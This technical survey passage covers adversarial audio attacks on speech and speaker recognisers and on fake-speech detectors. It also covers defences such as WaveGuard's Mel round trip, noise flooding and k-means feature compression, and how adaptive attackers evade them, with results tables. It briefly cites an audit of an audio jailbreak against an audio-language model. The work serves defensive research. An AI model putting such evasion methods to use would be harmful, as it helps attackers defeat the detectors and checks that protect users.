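A white-box attack that tries to get past both listeners and spectrogram checks alters the waveform and adds a penalty for changes in the spectrogram. When the network's accuracy was reduced to 40%, the penalty halved the change in the spectrogram and increased the waveform perturbation by only about a quarter. At a peak limit of 0.001, listeners rated the altered recordings as normal almost as often as clean ones, with a gap of less than five percentage points.

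The same approach failed when the attacker had no access to the system's internals. Such an attacker has to penalise changes in the layers of a substitute model, and this made the changes in the real system's spectrogram larger. Spectrogram checks are therefore a greater obstacle to black-box attackers than to white-box ones.

### Visible bands and effective bands

A perturbation may be easy to see in one band but fool the network through another. The attack that Pizarro and colleagues studied lost much of its effect without the highest frequencies, while Mehlman and colleagues saw the largest changes in the lower Mel bands. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) audited an audio-language model and found that a band's share of the perturbation's energy almost completely predicted how important the band appeared (a rank correlation of 0.95 across eight bands).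 At a finer resolution, however, one narrow band near 8,000 Hz remained unexplained.

Attackers can also avoid perturbing the upper half of the spectrum. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) tests a detector of computer-generated speech that specially protects frequencies from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz against an adaptive attacker who keeps the whole perturbation below 4,000 Hz.

| Attack on the speech detector | Peak limit | Equal error rate without protection | Equal error rate with protection |
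|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.19% | 0.53% |
| PGD | 0.002 | 11.42% | 3.81% |
| PGD below 4,000 Hz only | 0.005 | 22.10% | 7.93% |

The low-frequency attack did more damage than the unrestricted one in both columns, but its limit was 2.5 times as high, so the table doesn't show which band is more effective. A perturbation with no energy above 4,000 Hz can still mislead the detector. The protected version was more resistant, even in the range its frequency defence doesn't cover.

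*Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) tests an attack on detectors of computer-generated singing. The attack perturbs only the bands where the voice is loud. Filtering the high band was among the defences that weakened it most, but the attack remained effective against other detectors.

Masking-based perturbations may also be harder to detect from the recogniser's internal activity. Akinwande and colleagues compared each unit's activity with its activity on clean recordings and searched for sets of units that were unusually active together. The best layer gave a ranking score of 0.982 for Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, but only 0.755 for Qin and colleagues' masking-based attack on Lingvo. The recognisers differ, so masking may not be the reason for the lower score. Other layers scored far lower, and a defender would have to know in advance which layer to use.

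### Comparing transcripts before and after filtering

A detector can use the recogniser itself to test whether an attack depends on high frequencies. Tao and colleagues transcribe every recording twice, once as it arrives and once after a filter that weakens high frequencies. Ordinary speech should give nearly the same words both times. If the WER between the two transcripts is large, the detector flags the recording.

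They use recursive filters, which compute each output sample from recent inputs and earlier outputs. One of their examples is

y(n) = [x(n) + x(n−1) + y(n−2)] / 3.

A very slow oscillation passes through this filter unchanged. A tone at 4,000 Hz keeps about 35% of its amplitude, and one at 8,000 Hz disappears because its successive samples cancel.

The adaptive attacker computes the perturbation so that it survives the filter. Running the exact recursion at every step of the attack would take too much computation, so Tao and colleagues approximated it with a weighted sum of the 21 most recent input samples. Older samples have almost no effect on the output. They then tried a second defence, which draws new filter coefficients at random for every output sample.

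| Attack | Fixed filter, ordinary attack | Fixed filter, adaptive attack | Random filter, ordinary attack | Random filter, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner on DeepSpeech | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.972 | 0.963 |
| Carlini-Wagner on Lingvo | 1.000 | 0.711 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Masking-based on Lingvo | 1.000 | 0.761 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ranking scores for the fixed filter fell from nearly perfect to between 0.62 and 0.76. The attacks could work without the high frequencies, and an attacker who knew the filter could largely evade it.

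The random filter seems to withstand the same attacker, but this result is less certain. The adaptive tests used only 100 recordings, and the attacker again used an approximation of the filter. That approximation may be much less accurate for coefficients that change with every sample. If so, the gradient would mislead the attacker as a masked gradient does. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a better model of the randomness might evade the detector.

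## Rebuilding or disturbing the Mel representation as a defence

Converting a recording to a Mel spectrogram and back into sound removes many adversarial perturbations, even for recognisers that use Mel features themselves. A perturbation must be present in those features to affect such a recogniser, but the rebuilt sound has slightly different Mel features from the original, and an attack designed without the defence in mind rarely works after this change. Attacks that alter the speech sounds themselves still work much more often.

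### The Mel round trip in WaveGuard

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) compares a recogniser's transcripts of a recording before and after a transformation, much as Tao and colleagues do with a filter. It counts the single-character edits between the two transcripts and divides by the length of the longer one. If this character error rate exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the recording.

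One of their five transformations is a round trip through the Mel spectrogram.

1. Compute the STFT, keep the magnitudes and drop the phases.
2. Combine the magnitudes into 80 Mel bands and take the logarithm.
3. Undo the logarithm and estimate the magnitude of every frequency bin from the band values, using an approximate inverse of the Mel filters.
4. Estimate the phases with an algorithm such as Griffin-Lim.
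5. Apply the inverse STFT to get a waveform.

The defence works because steps 3 and 4 both introduce errors. If they reproduced the recogniser's own Mel grid exactly, the transcript could not change and the detector would miss every attack.

Suppose a filter weights two bins equally and the speech has magnitudes of 10 and 0 there. The band value preserves only their sum, so the inverse assigns 5 to each bin. This halves the total energy from 100 to 50, so a recogniser whose filters sum energies, as Whisper's do, would receive a value 3 dB lower.

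Phase estimation adds a second error. The estimated magnitudes and phases rarely form a consistent STFT, so the inverse STFT changes the magnitudes again.

Recognisers learn from varied recordings, so they can usually still transcribe ordinary speech despite such errors, but a perturbation tuned to one exact grid often stops working. In one of Hussain and colleagues' examples, an attack made DeepSpeech transcribe a speaker's sentence as a command to open a malicious website. After the round trip, DeepSpeech produced the real sentence with one letter missing.

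### WaveGuard against attackers who know about it

Hussain and colleagues first tested the defence against attacks that weren't designed to evade it, with 100 recordings per attack. With the Mel round trip, the detector was 100% accurate on Carlini and Wagner's attack and on two attacks by Qin and colleagues, one shaped by masking and one built to survive room echoes. Accuracy was 92% on a universal perturbation, a single fixed signal that garbles the transcript of almost any recording.

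Rounding every sample to 6 bits did nearly as well, with 95% to 99% on the targeted attacks and 88% on the universal one, so these results don't show any particular benefit of the Mel representation.

The adaptive attack on DeepSpeech shows the differences between the transformations more clearly. The attacker sums the CTC losses for the recording and its transformed version, aiming to make both produce the chosen phrase. Hussain and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of the Mel round trip, including Griffin-Lim, to get its gradient. The table gives peak amplitudes on a scale where a full-strength signal reaches 1.

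| Transformation | Peak limit | Average peak used | Chosen phrase survives transformation | Detector's ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 0.0025 | – | – |
| 6-bit rounding | 0.015 | 0.007 | 81% | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate and back | 0.015 | 0.010 | 78% | 0.31 |
| Mel round trip | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0% | 0.97 |
| Mel round trip | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Mel round trip | 0.122 | 0.075 | 31% | 0.48 |
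| Linear predictive coding | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0% | 0.94 |
| Linear predictive coding | 0.122 | 0.066 | 73% | 0.21 |

A score below 0.5 means the two transcripts agreed more closely for attacked recordings than for clean ones. Rounding and resampling failed against quiet perturbations. The attacker needed about 30 times as much amplitude to defeat the Mel round trip as to fool the undefended recogniser, and a listener would easily hear a perturbation that loud.

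Linear predictive coding uses no Mel filters. It describes each frame by a filter that models the vocal tract, then rebuilds the speech by passing random noise through that filter. It protected only somewhat less well than rebuilding from Mel features, so much of the benefit seems to come from rebuilding speech from a very compact description.

A stronger adaptive attack may also be possible. With a limit of 0.015, the attack produced the chosen phrase from the untransformed recording only 34% of the time, although without the defence an average peak of 0.0025 was enough to do so every time. The attack's two goals may conflict, or the gradient through Griffin-Lim's repeated rounds may mislead the search, as masked gradients do. The quality of the gradient clearly matters, because treating the transformation as if it changed nothing was enough to break rounding and filtering but failed against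 the Mel round trip. Hussain and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks only on DeepSpeech and only with chosen phrases, so an adaptive untargeted attack might do better.

The defence takes little computing time per recording. On an ordinary processor, the Mel round trip took 0.57 seconds, compared with 2.54 seconds for DeepSpeech to transcribe the recording, though the recogniser has to run twice.

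### Adding noise to the Mel grid

In tests by Mehlman and colleagues, rebuilding speech with a neural network called melGAN gave little protection by itself, so they added Gaussian noise to the Mel spectrogram before rebuilding the speech. They call this defence Mel-domain noise flooding. Because the rebuilt speech contains audible artefacts, they also retrained the recogniser, DeepSpeech2, on 70% rebuilt and 30% original recordings.

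They compared this with randomised smoothing of the waveform, using five noisy copies of each recording. Of the two attacks in the table, one limits the perturbation's total energy and the other limits its peak to 0.01.

| Defence | WER, no attack | WER, energy-limited attack | WER, peak-limited attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 87.9% | 115.4% |
| Noise on the waveform | 15.7% | 70.6% | 93.3% |
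| Rebuilding only | 14.8% | 84.2% | 104.0% |
| Noise on the Mel grid, then rebuilding | 16.0% | 52.4% | 65.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the noise. It raised WER on clean speech by 5 percentage points, and the recogniser still got about half the words wrong under attack. Against a quieter energy-limited attack, adding noise to the waveform worked just as well as adding it to the Mel grid (30.0% and 31.0% WER, respectively). Rebuilding without noise gave a higher WER than no defence (63.0% against 57.1%).

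Random noise also makes the gradient vary from one run to the next, which can hide a weakness from the attacker. When Mehlman and colleagues averaged the gradient over five runs, WER under the energy-limited attack rose from 52.4% to 63.3%. Averaging over more runs might raise the WER further.

### Why the measured bands are uneven

Mehlman and colleagues added noise whose variance in each Mel band was proportional to the average perturbation strength they had measured there, because the perturbations were strongest in the low bands. Under the energy-limited attack, this shaped noise gave a WER of 52.4%, compared with 64.0% for equal noise in every band.

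The low-frequency concentration seems to conflict with the even spectrum of attacks such as FAKEBOB. The scale of measurement may partly explain this. Suppose an evenly spread perturbation adds a magnitude of 0.02 to every bin, in phase with speech that has a magnitude of 10 in a low band and 0.1 in a high one. Because of the cross term, the energy rises by about 0.4 in the low band but only 0.0044 in the high band. In decibels, the rise is 0.017 dB in the low band and 1.6 dB in the high band. The same perturbation is therefore concentrated at low frequencies when we measure energy and at high frequencies when we measure its logarithm. Mehlman and colleagues describe their Mel spectrogram without a logarithm, so they may have measured energy.

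The attacks may also differ in how they spread energy across frequencies. Mehlman and colleagues derived the noise shape from an energy-limited attack, which can put most of its energy into the frequencies that affect the recogniser most. Peak-limited attacks such as FAKEBOB tend to have an even spectrum, so noise concentrated in the low bands may leave much of their perturbation undisturbed.

Their results fit this explanation. Under the peak-limited attack, equal noise gave a WER of 25.8%, far better than the 65.6% with shaped noise. Oddly, equal noise did much better here than under the energy-limited attack, even though that attack did less damage to the undefended recogniser. Still, the reversal shows that a defender who fits the noise to one attack can do badly against another.

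### Averaging similar frames

Software that identifies speakers can discard more of the grid than a speech recogniser can, because it doesn't need the order of the sounds. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses this in a defence called feature compression. The defence groups frames with similar features using the k-means algorithm, then replaces each group with its average. With half as many groups as frames, 400 frames become 200.

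Averaging weakens changes that differ from frame to frame. Across four frames, it halves the typical size of independent changes but preserves a change shared by all four. K-means also starts from randomly chosen frames, so the same recording produces different groups each time.

On a system that uses MFCCs to recognise ten speakers, the defence reduced accuracy on clean recordings from 99.8% to 94.0%. Part of the loss probably occurs because the defence disturbs the order of the frames before the system calculates how the features change over time. Compressing after that calculation kept clean accuracy at 99.4% but gave almost no protection against PGD.

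The next table shows attacks that did not account for the defence. Accuracy is the share of recordings for which the system still identified the speaker correctly.

| Attack | Average SNR | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAKEBOB | 31.4 dB | 19.8% | 85.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 32.8 dB | 0% | 16.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, lowest confidence | 53.0 dB | 6.5% | 91.4% |
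| Carlini-Wagner, highest confidence | 30.4 dB | 0% | 42.0% |

The FAKEBOB and PGD perturbations were about equally loud, but compression removed far more of FAKEBOB's effect. FAKEBOB stops soon after the system makes a mistake, while PGD keeps pushing the recording further into the wrong class. A defence that shifts the features slightly can easily undo an attack that only just succeeds. This probably also helps explain why WaveGuard detected Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech almost perfectly, since that attack keeps reducing its perturbation for as long as it still works.

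An attacker with access to the system can evade feature compression by averaging the gradient over many random groupings. Chen and colleagues then combined compression with adversarial training on another network, which uses filterbank features to distinguish 251 speakers. This time the attacker knew about the defence and averaged the gradient over 50 groupings.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB |
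|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.06% | 0% | 0.35% |
| Adversarial | 95.67% | 53.83% | 85.63% |
| Adversarial, with compression | 97.81% | 85.50% | 98.08% |

Compression improved both clean accuracy and robustness over adversarial training alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the random groupings, which give the network more varied training data. After they tuned the attack settings further, the accuracy advantage was 13.62 percentage points, and the attack required about a hundred times as much computation. That advantage is still useful, but it is well below the gap of nearly 32 points in the PGD column, so the first test overstated the benefit even though it looked thorough.

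### Keeping only slow changes

Pizarro and colleagues remove fast changes from the waveform before computing MFCCs. Their method, slow feature analysis, forms five signals from each pair of neighbouring samples: the two samples, their squares and their product. It transforms these so that they have equal variance and no correlation, then finds the weighted sum that changes least from one moment to the next and uses it as the new waveform.

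Averaging two neighbouring samples roughly shows the effect, though the method can also use the squares. Averaging keeps 98% of the amplitude of a 1,000 Hz tone and 71% of a 4,000 Hz tone, and removes an 8,000 Hz tone.

They tested slow features, a 7,000 Hz low-pass filter and both together on their small spoken-digit recogniser, retraining it for each version. The last column gives the WER of the output against the attacker's target digits, so a high value means the attack failed.

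| Preprocessing | WER on clean speech | WER against the attacker's digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79% | 10.46% |
| Slow features | 2.28% | 43.50% |
| Low-pass filter | 0.80% | 44.32% |
| Both | 2.21% | 94.14% |

The combination kept the attacker's digits out of the transcripts almost completely but nearly tripled the errors on clean speech. Stopping the attack also doesn't necessarily restore the original words. In one example, a speaker said "five seven" and the attack changed the transcript to "eight six five". After either slow feature analysis or low-pass filtering, the recogniser produced "five five".

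Pizarro and colleagues left adaptive attacks for later work, but there is reason to expect such attacks to succeed. In Chen and colleagues' speaker-recognition tests, accuracy under PGD stayed at 0% with a low-pass filter, even though the attack didn't account for the filter. Their attack was untargeted, which is easier than forcing a system to output particular digits, but the result shows that a strong perturbation doesn't have to depend on the highest frequencies.

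### Training with perturbations in chosen bands

A defender can also disturb the Mel grid during training and leave recordings untouched afterwards. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* does this for a Whisper-based detector of computer-generated speech. At each training step, PGD searches for a small change to the top quarter of the 80 Mel bands, roughly 4,000 to 8,000 Hz, that makes the detector's answer worse. The detector then trains on both the original and altered grids.

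Each cell can change by at most 0.01 on the normalised grid, or about 0.4 dB with Whisper's scaling. The method targets high frequencies because software that generates speech tends to leave artefacts there, and a detector that relies on faint artefacts may fail when noise or compression removes them.

| Bands perturbed in training | Equal error rate on unfamiliar speech generators |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19% |
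| Below 4,000 Hz | 1.28% |
| All | 1.15% |
| 4,000 to 8,000 Hz | 0.91% |

High-band training misclassified about 90 fewer of the 37,854 real recordings and 120 fewer of the 50,000 fake ones than full-band training did. That difference is larger than chance variation between recordings would normally produce, though retraining the same detector could also shift the result. When the test recordings contained background noise or changes in speed and volume, high-band training reduced the equal error rate from 3.57% to 2.44%.

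These gains are for clean and ordinarily distorted recordings. The detector tested against adversarial attacks also had a second new component, which adapts the compression of Whisper's internal features to each recording, so those tests don't isolate the effect of the Mel-band training. The training also perturbs each cell freely, including in ways that no sound could produce. It adds no computation when the detector is in use, but five PGD steps increased training time by about 115% on the small Whisper model.

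### Speech that an attacker rebuilds

Liao and colleagues tested WaveGuard and a low-pass filter for cleaning up attacked recordings before Whisper-small transcribes them. The attacks included their own, which alters learned speech features and generates a new waveform from them, and the silencing snippet by Raina and colleagues. None of the attacks was adapted to the defences.

| Attack | WER, no defence | WER, WaveGuard | WER, low-pass filter |
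|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 6.76% | 6.45% |
| PGD on the waveform | 61.06% | 15.47% | 16.28% |
| Silencing snippet | 99.52% | 7.62% | 7.52% |
| VMI-FGSM on the waveform | 78.84% | 55.36% | 42.04% |
| Attack through learned features | 75.43% | 57.03% | 68.39% |

WaveGuard removed most of PGD's effect, but the WER was still 57.03% under the attack through learned features. The contrast was sharper on Mandarin recordings, where WaveGuard reduced the character error rate from 69.01% to 12.67% under PGD but only from 72.25% to 70.34% under the learned-feature attack. These figures may depend on which of WaveGuard's transformations Liao and colleagues used, so they do not necessarily test the Mel round trip.

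These defences work best when the attacked recording is the original speech plus a signal that a small disturbance can break. The attack through learned features instead uses a vocoder to generate every sample anew, and the harmful part of the result is altered speech sounds. If the attack moves some of a vowel's energy into a neighbouring Mel band, for example, accurately converting the audio to Mel features and back will preserve that change along with the rest of the vowel.

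Such changes can be substantial even when the spectrogram looks almost the same. In one example, the Mel spectrograms of the original and attacked recordings had a correlation of r = 0.9733, which leaves about 5% of the variation (1 − r²) unexplained. If the cells of a recording typically vary by 15 dB around their mean, the unexplained part is about 15 × √0.053, or 3.4 dB per cell, many times the 0.4 dB limit in the Mel-band training.

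Filtering doesn't remove these changes either. Liao and colleagues penalise energy above 6,000 Hz while they compute the attack, so it should depend little on the frequencies that a low-pass filter removes. The attack also worked after they played 100 attacked recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them again with smartphones, which disturbs the audio much more than filtering does. WER was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean recordings treated the same way.

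An attack can also get past WaveGuard without generating a new waveform. VMI-FGSM adds a perturbation to the samples in the usual way, and the WER was still 55.36% with WaveGuard. An attack that transfers between models has to work despite differences in how they respond, which probably also helps it survive small changes to the sound.

Liao and colleagues measured the errors that remained after the transformation, whereas Hussain and colleagues designed WaveGuard to flag a recording when two transcripts differ. Under the learned-feature attack, WER fell from 75.43% to 57.03%, so at least some transcripts changed. WaveGuard might therefore still flag many of these recordings, even though it can't recover the words.
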